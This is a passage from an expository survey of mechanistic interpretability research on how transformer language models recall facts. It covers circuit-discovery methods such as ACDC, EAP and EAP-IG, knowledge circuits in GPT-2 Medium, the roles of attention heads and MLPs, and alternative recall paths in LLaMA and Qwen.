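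The order of the tests can also affect the result. If two edges can substitute for each other, the algorithm may delete whichever it tests first and keep the other, so the circuit it finds may not be the only one that works. Small losses can also accumulate. A thousand deletions that each lower the log probability of the answer by 0.005 would together divide its probability by about 150, although each deletion passed the test. A circuit can therefore do much worse than its model even on the prompts used to build it.

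ACDC has done well at recovering some circuits that researchers had already found by hand. One of them, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which were in the manual circuit, and it recovered all five types of component. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a network whose weights they had reset. The resulting circuits matched the full network much less well than those from the trained network did, which is some evidence that ACDC does not simply find a circuit in any network. But its performance varied a good deal with the metric, threshold and ablation values.

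### Cheaper scores from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. GPT-2 Medium, the model in Yao and colleagues' main experiment, has 24 layers of 16 heads and 80,965 edges, counted the same way as the 26 in the toy model. Finding a circuit for one type of knowledge took Yao and colleagues one to two days.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed estimating all the scores at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs two prompts, a clean one such as the France prompt and a corrupted one such as the Spain prompt. Let L be a loss that rises as the model does worse on the clean prompt. The effect of swapping in the corrupted value on one edge is approximately

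EAP(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient is taken at the clean value. This multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the loss at the starting point. It takes one run on each prompt plus one backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients in training. The experimenter then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.

EAP recovered the manual circuit better than ACDC did on two of three tasks with known circuits, even though its estimates of edge effects are not very accurate. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared these estimates with the effects of patching each edge and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with EAP tending to overestimate effects about twofold. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

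EAP can also miss an important edge completely when the loss happens to be flat at the clean value. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this with integrated gradients, the technique that Dai and colleagues had used to score knowledge neurons. Hanna and colleagues blend the input embeddings of the two prompts, moving in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and average the gradient along the way. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

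EAP-IG(u, v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_(k=1..m) ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v

Here z_u is the output of node u on the clean prompt, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. Inside the loss, z and z′ are the input embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The derivative is with respect to the input of node v, and m is the number of steps, which Hanna and colleagues set to 5.

For example, suppose an edge carries a single number a. The loss falls steadily by 1 as a rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, so corrupting the edge raises the loss by 1. EAP uses the slope at the clean value, which is zero, so it scores the edge zero. If a changes evenly as the prompts blend, EAP-IG with five steps takes the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives 0.8,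 close to the true effect of 1.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 small. One of their six tasks tests factual recall, with the model completing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". They measured faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with values from a prompt about another capital. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model given the other prompt. On this task EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP at every circuit size. But on the John-and-Mary task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at around 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

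EAP-IG has since become a common choice. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which proposes a way to edit facts through circuits, uses it because plain gradients often miss important intermediate nodes. In *MIB*, a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that attribution methods like these and methods that train an on-off mask over the model's parts located circuits best.

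The gradient methods are faster than ACDC, but they can miss edges that back each other up. ACDC tests each edge after earlier deletions, so once it has removed one of two interchangeable edges, the other becomes essential and stays in the circuit. The gradient methods score every edge with all the others in place, so two interchangeable edges can both score close to zero, and the circuit may lose both.

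### How well the circuits work alone

Yao and colleagues chose 14 linguistic, commonsense, factual and social-bias relations from an existing dataset. They split the data for each relation into validation and test halves. They built one circuit per relation from validation examples that the full model mostly got right, then deleted every edge outside the circuit and ran what was left.

They counted an answer as correct if the object was among the model's ten most probable next tokens, a measure known as Hit@10. On the validation data, the full model scored 1.00 for every relation except antonyms, where it scored 0.80. The other results for GPT-2 Medium were:

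| Kind | Relation | Edges in circuit | Circuit, validation | Model, test | Circuit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Adjective antonym | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Linguistic | First letter of word | 432 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Linguistic | Last letter of word | 230 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Commonsense | Category of object | 102 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Commonsense | Inside color of fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
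| Commonsense | Work location | 422 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Factual | Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Factual | Country of landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Factual | Language of country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Factual | Native language of person | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Bias | Religion from name | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Bias | Age from occupation | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
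| Bias | Gender from occupation | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Bias | Birthplace from name | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| | Average | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The full model averaged 0.98 on the validation data, so the circuits kept about three quarters of its performance. They used 92 to 573 of the graph's 80,965 edges, or 0.1% to 0.7%. Yao and colleagues give a more cautious figure of less than 10% of the graph. Random circuits of the same size, with edges chosen to keep the graph connected, scored 0.00 on all 14 relations.

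An impressively small number of edges is enough to put the right language or landmark country among the model's top answers. The circuits also worked on facts not used in the search, which is hard to explain if the algorithm merely fitted the validation prompts. Still, there are several reasons to be careful with these numbers.

Hit@10 is a lenient measure because the model's actual answer is its top token, and a circuit can score 1.00 without ever ranking the right object first. This matters most for relations with few possible answers, such as gender or age, where the top ten tokens may include nearly all of them.

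The random circuits are also a weak comparison. A network reduced to a few hundred random edges out of 80,965 probably cannot produce sensible text at all, let alone name a country's capital. Their score of zero shows that not every small subgraph would work. A harder test would be to run the circuit for one relation on prompts for another.

For some relations, the full model recalls so little on the test data that the circuit has little to reproduce. The capital-city circuit scored 1.00 in validation, but both it and the full model scored 0.00 on the test data. That zero is puzzling because Yao and colleagues' appendix lists GPT-2 Medium as correct on all 24 capitals in the dataset, also by Hit@10. It also lists all 24 official languages as correct, while the test score was 0.16. The researchers chose validation facts that the model got right, so its failures could be concentrated in the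 test half. But that cannot explain the result for capitals, since the appendix records no failures there.

Some of the test sets must also have been tiny. If the 24 official languages were split evenly, the test half had 12, and the scores of 0.16 and 0.75 correspond to two correct answers for the model and nine for the circuit. The largest gains in the table therefore depend on only a few prompts.

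Fruit color is the clearest failure. Its circuit has 433 edges, more than most of the others, but scored only 0.20 on the same examples used in the search, where the full model scored 1.00. For this relation, the edges that passed the test one at a time were not enough together to match the full model.

### When a circuit beats its model

On the test data, the circuits scored slightly higher on average than the full model, 0.47 against 0.44. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits capture the relevant knowledge and that noise from other components interferes with it in the full model. If so, the model stores knowledge that doesn't always show up in its answers, and isolating the circuit makes that knowledge easier to see.

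The toy search suggests a more mundane explanation. The score rewards any deletion that makes the right answer more probable, so the algorithm removes whatever lowers that probability, including useful parts of the computation as well as noise. Hanna and colleagues note that selecting edges by signed score produces a circuit that performs better but omits important components that lower performance, so they rank edges by absolute score.

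A second possibility is that the circuit has become better at producing the right type of answer but no better at recalling the particular fact. Suppose the search keeps edges that promote language names in general and removes edges that promote common words such as "a" and "the". Several major languages could then enter the top ten for every country, and Hit@10 would rise even if the circuit could hardly tell France from Spain. Hit@10 cannot distinguish this from better recall of the fact, but one could check by comparing the right language with the other languages, as the patching example did with "French" and "Spanish".

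Whether beating the model counts as success depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. They start from the ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference in logits between the right answer and a competing one, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. They then compute two scores across many circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio averages f, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance averages |1 − f|, so zero is best.

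If the full model's logit difference is 4, the empty circuit's is 0 and the circuit's is 6, then f = 1.5. This raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.5 in the second. The first score is suited to finding components that promote an answer, and the second to explaining how the model arrives at its answer, including the parts that promote wrong answers.

Yao and colleagues did not report these scores, but the same idea can be applied roughly to their table. The two test averages, 0.47 and 0.44, are close, but on individual relations the circuit's score differs from the model's by an average of 0.24. It is higher for five relations, lower for four and equal for five. The averages are close largely because gains on languages and birthplaces cancel out losses on fruit colors and gender. The circuits therefore match the full model's behavior much less closely than the averages suggest.

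Yao and colleagues call their test of a circuit's standalone performance "completeness", but Hanna and colleagues use that word for the stricter requirement that a circuit include every important component, even those that inhibit the behaviour. A circuit can therefore do well on Yao and colleagues' test without being complete in Hanna and colleagues' sense.

### One circuit for a whole relation

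Yao and colleagues define a knowledge circuit for a single triple and examine circuits for individual facts, including the one about French. But the circuits in the table are for relations, so a single set of 329 edges has to produce both French for France and Portuguese for Brazil.

The circuit's edges are the same for every country, so they cannot distinguish France from Brazil. The difference has to come from the input and from the weights inside the heads and MLPs, which the circuit includes whole. The circuit is therefore closer to a description of how the model looks up official languages than to a record of any one country's language. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their nodes are coarse and that the neurons within an MLP may need separate study.

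Such a circuit may not be specific to one relation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, the John-and-Mary sentences and school science questions. For each task, the researchers kept the heads and MLP layers that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, the selection was stable, and a typical prompt's top components overlapped with the task's circuit by 88.6%. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With a second method, relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points.

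The two methods also selected largely different components for the same task. Of all the components that either method selected, both selected only 23%. By the same measure, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. If circuits for addition and science questions share this much, circuits for capitals and official languages probably share at least as much.

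These circuits were sets of nodes, however, and comparing edges gives the circuit view more support. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small. Node overlap was at least about 25% for every pair of circuits, but edge overlap was often only 5–15%. When they ran one task's circuit on another task, it usually scored close to zero. Tasks may share components but connect them in more task-specific ways, which is roughly what one would expect if facts depend on how components work together.

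Related factual tasks were an exception. The circuits for naming a capital's country and a country's capital each worked for the other task. Yao and colleagues likewise found that the circuits for a relation between superheroes and people and its reverse shared about 70% of their nodes. Hanna and colleagues also tested a third task, naming the category of a thing, such as gems for diamonds. The category circuit reached 0.61 on naming a capital's country, while the circuit for that task reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which may explain the difference. The result could also mean that these circuits partly capture a general procedure for retrieving a property of a word.

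### How a knowledge circuit differs from an MLP memory

The two views are easy to mistake for rival answers to one question, but their supporters look for different objects with different tests.

| | Localized MLP memory | Knowledge circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A few neurons, or a band of middle MLP layers | Edges between whole attention heads and whole MLP layers |
| Token position | A particular one, such as the last token of the subject | All positions together |
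| Selection test | A gradient score for each neuron, or restoring states after corrupting the subject | Removing edges one at a time and keeping those that the answer depends on |
| Success criterion | Restoring, suppressing or rewriting the answer by changing the located part | Producing the answer with everything outside the circuit removed |
| Claim about storage | MLP weights hold the fact, and attention carries it | Heads and MLPs hold and express the fact together |

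A comparison in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows that causal tracing and ACDC have nearly opposite success criteria. In causal tracing, the experimenter restores one part of the network, and the rest can still process that part's output. In ACDC, the experimenter damages everything outside the circuit. A middle MLP layer can easily pass the first test and fail the second, because it needs attention heads to move its output to the last token. Failing the second test would not count against the claim that the layer stores the fact.

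A circuit must include the heads that bring information from "France" to "is", whether those heads add knowledge or only copy it. An MLP node in GPT-2 Medium is a whole layer of 4,096 neurons, large enough to hold a memory of the kind that Meng and colleagues describe. Someone could therefore accept every circuit in Yao and colleagues' table and still hold that all the facts are in the MLP nodes. To support the last row of the circuit column, one has to find out what the heads in these circuits contribute.

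## What the heads and MLPs in a knowledge circuit do

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out which parts of recall depend on MLPs and which on attention. (Mor Geva had also led the study of MLPs as key-value memories.) They describe three steps. In "Beats Music is owned by", which a model completes with "Apple", these are:

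1. **Subject enrichment.** Early MLP layers add information about the company to the residual stream at "Music", the last token of the subject.
2. **Relation propagation.** Attention heads carry information about "is owned by" to the last position of the prompt.
3. **Attribute extraction.** Heads in higher layers draw on the enriched state at "Music" and write "Apple" to the last position.

The first step is close to Meng and colleagues' account. In the third step, the heads pick out one property, whereas Meng and colleagues described attention as copying everything the MLPs had recalled.

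### Evidence for the three steps

To find out when information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout. They set the attention scores between the last position and certain earlier ones to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They did this for all heads in nine adjacent layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model could complete.

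Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to arrive before information about the subject, and Geva and colleagues saw the same order when the relation came first in the prompt. Information can still pass through other layers when a connection is blocked, so a small drop would not show that the connection is unimportant.

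To measure subject enrichment, researchers applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. For "Iron Man", the tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings. Zeroing ten adjacent early MLP layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Because the measure counts any related word, it shows that the hidden state is rich in associations but not that it contains every fact about the subject.

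To measure extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token of an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. It did in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers at the same position. When the attention output ranked the answer first, the state at the subject had ranked it about 1,000th on average, so the heads did more than pass on the most prominent token there. The heads also depended on the enrichment, since giving them subject states from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

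These results support the view that early MLPs store localized facts, but they suggest that attention plays a larger part in choosing the answer than that view implies. They do not show whether the heads also draw on facts stored in their own weights.

### How several partial answers add up

In the three-step account, the relation reaches the last position first, and the heads then use it to select the right property of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that much of this selection is cruder. Some heads promote properties of the subject, others promote answers of the right type, and the correct answer scores highest because both groups promote it.

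They relied on the fact that a head's output is a sum over positions. Leaving out the rescaling of the stream, position j changes the logit of token t by

contribution(j, t) = a_(end,j) · (x_j · W_OV) · u_t

where a_(end,j) is the attention weight from the last position to position j, and u_t is the column of the unembedding matrix for token t. This makes it possible to measure how much of a head's support for "French" comes from "France" and how much from "official language". Applying it to 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues describe four mechanisms:

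- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They promote properties of the subject, whatever the prompt asks.
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many answers of the right type and do not favor the correct one.
- Mixed heads fall in between and do both.
- MLP layers at the last position also promote many answers of the right type.

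Subject heads often "misfire": a head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The model's output shows the effects of both kinds of head. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the three highest-scoring attributes that Chughtai and colleagues checked were Italy, Albania and Rome, in that order. Albania is a country, but not the one the Colosseum is in, and Rome is the Colosseum's city.

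The following invented logits for the French prompt show how the summed logits can favor the correct answer even when each component alone favors a wrong one. The example omits mixed heads for simplicity.

| Source | French | Paris | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Relation heads | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| MLPs at the last position | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
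| Total | 5.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

"Paris" would score highest from the subject heads alone, and "English" would score highest from either of the other two sources alone. If these four tokens were the only options, "French" would have a probability of at most 36% from any single source, but 67% from the total. For a prompt about Spain, only the first of the three source rows would need to change.

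Real heads show the same pattern. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the mixed head L22H15 (layer 22, head 15, both counted from zero) adds 1.082 to the logit of "games" and 1.026 to that of "basketball" through the relation tokens. It adds another 0.397 to "basketball" through the subject tokens, which makes "basketball" the top word in the head's total output.

Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive when several components each support the right answer, differ in what else they support, and do better together than alone. In their data, subject heads supplied 18% of the final logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered the logit.

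The balance varied a lot between relations. For sports, the model's loss was 0.68, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 51% for the right answer. Removing the subject heads' direct contributions to the output raised the loss by 17%, reducing that probability to about 45%. Removing the MLPs' direct contributions raised the loss by 483%, reducing the probability to about 2%. Subject heads may matter little for sports because seven of the ten most influential heads were mixed, so they also carried information about the player.

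Head types are less distinct in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, a head that attended only to the relation still promoted the correct sport for each player. The player's name comes first in these prompts, so earlier heads could already have copied "basketball" to the word "sport". When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the effect disappeared. This copying can't happen in "The official language of France is", because the relation comes before the subject and can't attend to it.

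Geva and colleagues' extraction results don't settle which account is right, because the researchers examined the combined output of all the heads in a layer. A layer could put "Apple" first because one head extracted it or because a subject head and a relation head both supported it. Chughtai and colleagues found heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an understandable way, as the three-step account would predict, but only a handful, all related to countries.

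### Passing an argument to a function

In a third account, the heads pass along the subject and an MLP converts it into the answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that MLP layers often carry out a key step in tasks such as naming capitals by adding a simple vector to the residual stream. They compared this to analogies between word vectors, in which Poland is to Warsaw as China is to Beijing.

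Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, worked out the steps in more detail. They combined 15 countries with 15 wordings of "The capital of X is" and ran the prompts mainly on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers:

1. Heads L9H8 and L10H0 attend to the country and write its name to the last position. The name is the "argument".
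2. The MLP in layer 9 makes the argument stand out from what the other heads have written.
3. The MLP in layer 10 applies a function like "get capital", which moves the prediction from "France" to "Paris".

The logit lens supports the order of events. At the last position, the country becomes prominent in layer 9, and the capital overtakes it only after the MLP in layer 10. But that MLP's own output, viewed through the lens, contained neither name. To understand its effect, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output as

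MLP output ≈ b + Σ_h w_h · a_h + w_r · r

where a_h is the output of head h in the same layer, r is the stream entering the layer, and the w's are fitted weights. The vector b is what remains after the fit, and it is the same for every prompt.

In layer 9, L9H8 received the largest weight, but it was only 0.08, so the MLP strengthened that head's output by about 8%. Most of the other heads had negative weights. The second step therefore seems to damp other heads more than it amplifies L9H8.

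For the third step, Lv and colleagues projected b from layer 10 onto the plane containing the output vectors for a country and its capital. The projection pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be a perfect match). For any one country this is weak evidence, because a randomly oriented vector would score that high about one time in ten. The consistency of the result is more persuasive. The similarity was 0.944 with prompts of the form "X's capital is", and in GPT-2 Medium, b was best aligned at the layer where capitals overtook countries, although the similarity there was only 0.661.

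A fixed vector can shift the prediction from country names towards capital names in general, but it cannot contain 15 separate facts. The link between France and Paris has to come from somewhere else, such as the residual stream or the arrangement of the word vectors. L9H8 may supply part of it. When Lv and colleagues applied this head's copying matrix to the country's hidden state, the right capital was often among the top five tokens. They call this "partial function application", which makes it harder to distinguish passing an argument from extracting an answer.

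The account does not fit every model tested. When OPT-1.3B completed a prompt about the capital of England, the relevant MLP moved the prediction from "England" mainly towards "not" (similarity 0.778) and hardly towards "London" (0.1).

Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer lowers the probability of the right answer. Its heads add common words such as "and", and its MLP pushes the prediction towards an average token. Cancelling both effects in GPT-2 small raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. This kind of suppression may explain why some of Yao and colleagues' circuits scored higher than the full model.

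### The circuit for the official language of France

Yao and colleagues used these accounts, the logit lens, and the heads' attention patterns to interpret the circuit for "The official language of France is" in GPT-2 Medium.

| Component | Type | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| L7H14 | Relation head | Promotes languages such as "Arabic", and is the main input that activates L14H7 |
| L14H13 | Relation head | Promotes "language" and "Language", and feeds MLP 17 |
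| L14H7 | Mover head | Attends to "France", promotes "French", and feeds both MLP 17 and the output |
| L15H0 | Not classified | Feeds MLP 17 |
| MLP 17 | MLP layer | Combines its inputs, after which "French" is the top token |
| L18H14 | Relation head | Strengthens the answer |
| L20H6 | Mover head | Strengthens the answer |

The most contested component is L14H7. Yao and colleagues think it extracts the answer, in Geva and colleagues' sense, rather than passing "France" to the last position as an argument for MLP 17 to turn into "French". Their first reason is that its output already contains "French". Second, it has an important edge directly to the output, so no later MLP could convert the country into the language on that path. Third, the probability of "France" at the last position stays close to zero in every layer, whereas on Lv and colleagues' account it should rise before the probability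 of "French" does.

The direct edge is the best of these reasons, because the circuit search keeps an edge only if removing it makes "French" less likely. The other two depend on the logit lens, which missed the MLP's effect in Lv and colleagues' study. "France" and "French" are also hard to tell apart because related words tend to have similar vectors, so a head that copied the country's name might raise the scores of both. A relation whose answers don't resemble their subjects would give a clearer test.

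Both accounts could also be right, but for different relations. Lv and colleagues found that the country ranked above its capital until layer 15 in the same model, GPT-2 Medium. Yao and colleagues note that the evidence for argument passing comes from only a few tasks, and report that the subject rarely outranked the answer by much at the last position in their own circuits.

The trace also differs from Geva and colleagues' account in its timing. They place extraction in the upper layers, but Yao and colleagues saw the rank of "French" improve gradually through the early and middle layers before MLP 17 moved it to first place.

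To check the two main types of head, Yao and colleagues ablated one of each:

- Without a mover head, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more probable. The model still produced languages but was less tied to the right country.
- Without a relation head, words such as "a" and "that" became more probable. The model lost some of its tendency to name a language at all.

The additive account predicts this. Removing the subject heads from the invented table leaves "English" ahead of "French" by 4.3 to 3.7. The account also implies that Yao and colleagues' search finds heads that help with the type of answer as well as heads that help with the particular fact, because it scores edges by the probability of the right answer. Patching between the France and Spain prompts would mostly miss the heads that help with the type of answer, because the model uses them for both prompts. Chughtai and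 colleagues make the same criticism of earlier research on the John-and-Mary circuit, which explained how the model chooses between two names but not how it determines that a name should come next.

The full trace describes one prompt in one model, and the ablations illustrate one example. Yao and colleagues think L7H14 signals L14H7 to act, but they say this is a hypothesis that needs further investigation.

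### Heads that serve several relations

L7H14 also appears in the circuit for official currencies. A head that signaled only "language" would not help there, so L7H14 may respond to something broader, such as official facts about countries. Another head, L21H12, appears in the circuits for a city's country, the birthplace suggested by a name, and a country's language. Yao and colleagues suggest that such heads handle a topic rather than a single relation.

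Other models have similar heads. In Pythia-2.8b, L13H31 is an important relation head for both sports and countries. In GPT-2 small, L10H0 is active both for capitals and for prompts asking which company developed a product, while L9H8 is active only for capitals. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how specific a relation is, estimated from the range of answers it allows, predicts how far its features concentrate in single heads, which is one possible explanation for such differences.

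When a head is reused across circuits, it is harder to say that it holds a particular fact. If L21H12 contributes to facts about many countries, ablating it could impair recall of all of them, and its presence in the French circuit does not show that it contains anything about France.

The roles of heads and MLPs also vary with the type of model. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the answer's rank improved gradually over many layers in GPT-2 models but sharply within a few layers in TinyLlama, where fewer heads had a clear role. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found a larger difference between GPT-type models, where early MLP layers played a key part in recall, and Qwen-type models, where recall depended more on attention than on MLPs. Most of the head-by-head evidence comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, so it may not describe newer models well.

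### When the model gives a wrong answer

If a circuit carries a fact, an error in recalling that fact should be traceable to a fault in the circuit. Yao and colleagues traced one such error in GPT-2 Medium, which completed "The official currency of Malaysia is called" with "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit".

Before layer 15, "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" were both becoming more likely predictions. The mover head L15H10 then promoted "Malaysian". "Ringgit" recovered somewhat in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to become the top prediction. Yao and colleagues conclude that in factual errors, the circuit either lacks an effective mover head or has one that selects the wrong information.

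This looks like an error by a subject head. "Malaysian" is closely associated with the subject but is the wrong type of answer, and the components that favor currencies were apparently too weak to correct it. If so, the model had stored some record of the right currency but failed to retrieve it, which would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often encode facts they cannot recall.

But the conclusion is much broader than the evidence, which is a published trace of a single prompt that relies on the logit lens. A stronger test would ablate L15H10, check whether "Ringgit" becomes the top answer, and repeat this on many errors. The account also doesn't cover errors where the model never learned the fact, which no change to the mover heads could fix.

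### When the prompt contains an example

A model may correctly answer a question it would otherwise get wrong if the prompt includes a similar example, which is called in-context learning. Yao and colleagues compared circuits with and without an example such as "The comparative form of small is smaller". With the example, the circuit included new heads that attended mainly to the example and behaved like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

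To see whether the new heads mattered, Yao and colleagues ablated them and compared the result with ablating randomly chosen heads:

| Relation | Full model | New heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of adjective | 62.24 | 32.55 | 58.18 |
| Sentiment of word | 89.02 | 55.50 | 88.61 |
| Phase of substance | 78.74 | 52.85 | 71.24 |
| Gender from occupation | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 |
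| Occupation of person | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 |

Ablating the new heads lowered the score by 25.7 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random heads. This is stronger evidence than the Malaysian case because it covers five relations and intervenes on the model. But random heads are a weak baseline, since many heads contribute little to any one task. Ablating equally influential heads from the original circuit would show whether the new ones are especially important for using the example.

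Of the relations in the table, Yao and colleagues class only the last, a person's occupation, as factual knowledge, and it had the smallest drop in points. An example about one person can show the model what type of answer to give, but not what another person does for a living.

Lv and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small. Without examples, the model tended to continue "The capital of X is" with a safe choice such as "not". With one or two examples, the head L8H6 attended to the capital in the example, which may have indicated that the answer should be a city. Another mover head, L8H11, became more influential, and the country and its capital became prominent at layer 8 instead of layer 9. The heads that mattered most without examples, L9H8 and L10H0, remained influential, so the examples seem to have added to the existing circuit without replacing it.

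## The case that each fact has several interchangeable paths

A circuit search gives one circuit and a causal trace gives one site, even if the model has several paths for recalling the fact. Hochman and colleagues searched for additional paths and found a second one for about four in five of the facts they tested.

### Finding a path for one fact

The analysis covers the subject's tokens, where subject enrichment takes place, and treats each transformer layer, heads and MLP together, as a single step. An attribute-computation path is a set of layers that is enough for the model to answer correctly when the subject's representation passes through only those layers. The path is minimal if removing any one layer makes the answer wrong. One fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths, so a minimal path is not necessarily the shortest.

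A layer only adds to the residual stream, so skipping it leaves out what it would have added. A path made up of layers 4 and 8 therefore gives the subject's embedding plus what those two layers add.

The search uses two operations, locking and isolating. Locking copies the subject's state after one layer into all later layers, so they cannot change it. Isolating sends the subject through the chosen layers only. The first chosen layer receives the subject's embedding, and each later one receives the previous chosen layer's output. The skipped layers receive values from a prompt about someone else, so any information that other tokens draw from them is about the wrong person.

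For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the right answer is "German". The substitute prompt is about Bill Gates, for whom the model answers "English". The search goes like this:

1. Lock the subject's state after each layer in turn, starting from the bottom. Layer 9 is the first that still gives "German", so the path can end there.
2. From the embedding, jump over as many layers as possible. Jumping to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 gives "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
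3. Do the same from the output of layer 4. The longest jump that works leads to layer 8.
4. Stop when locking the latest output is enough for "German", or when the path reaches layer 9.

This gives the primary path. To find an alternative, Hochman and colleagues repeat the search without the limit from step 1, so the path can end at any layer.

### What the paths look like

They ran the search on LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that the model completed correctly.

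| | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Mean length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |

In LLaMA, 80.1% of the facts had an alternative to the primary path, as did 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path worked when joined to the end of the other. This suggests that the two paths often pass through states that the same later layers can use.

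In LLaMA, 33.1% of primary paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen. So about two thirds of LLaMA's primary paths are unbroken runs of early layers. On average, all of LLaMA's primary paths taken together leave out only 0.7 of the 5.6 layers up to their end. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen's primary paths and the alternative paths much better than LLaMA's primary paths.

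Hochman and colleagues then tested whether the state at the end of a path contains everything the model needs. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer.

| Intervention at the subject | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the final state and later ones with the other person's | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
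| Put the final state in all later layers and the other person's values in earlier ones | 55.5% | 23.4% | 44.0% | 23.2% |
| Put the final state in the path's layers and all later ones | 65.6% | 51.8% | 46.8% | 35.5% |
| Put the final state in every layer | 63.0% | 38.1% | 37.4% | 21.4% |

The first row shows that the final state is nearly always necessary, and the second shows that it is often not sufficient by itself. Locking made the final state look sufficient because it leaves the subject's earlier states intact, and later tokens can still use them.

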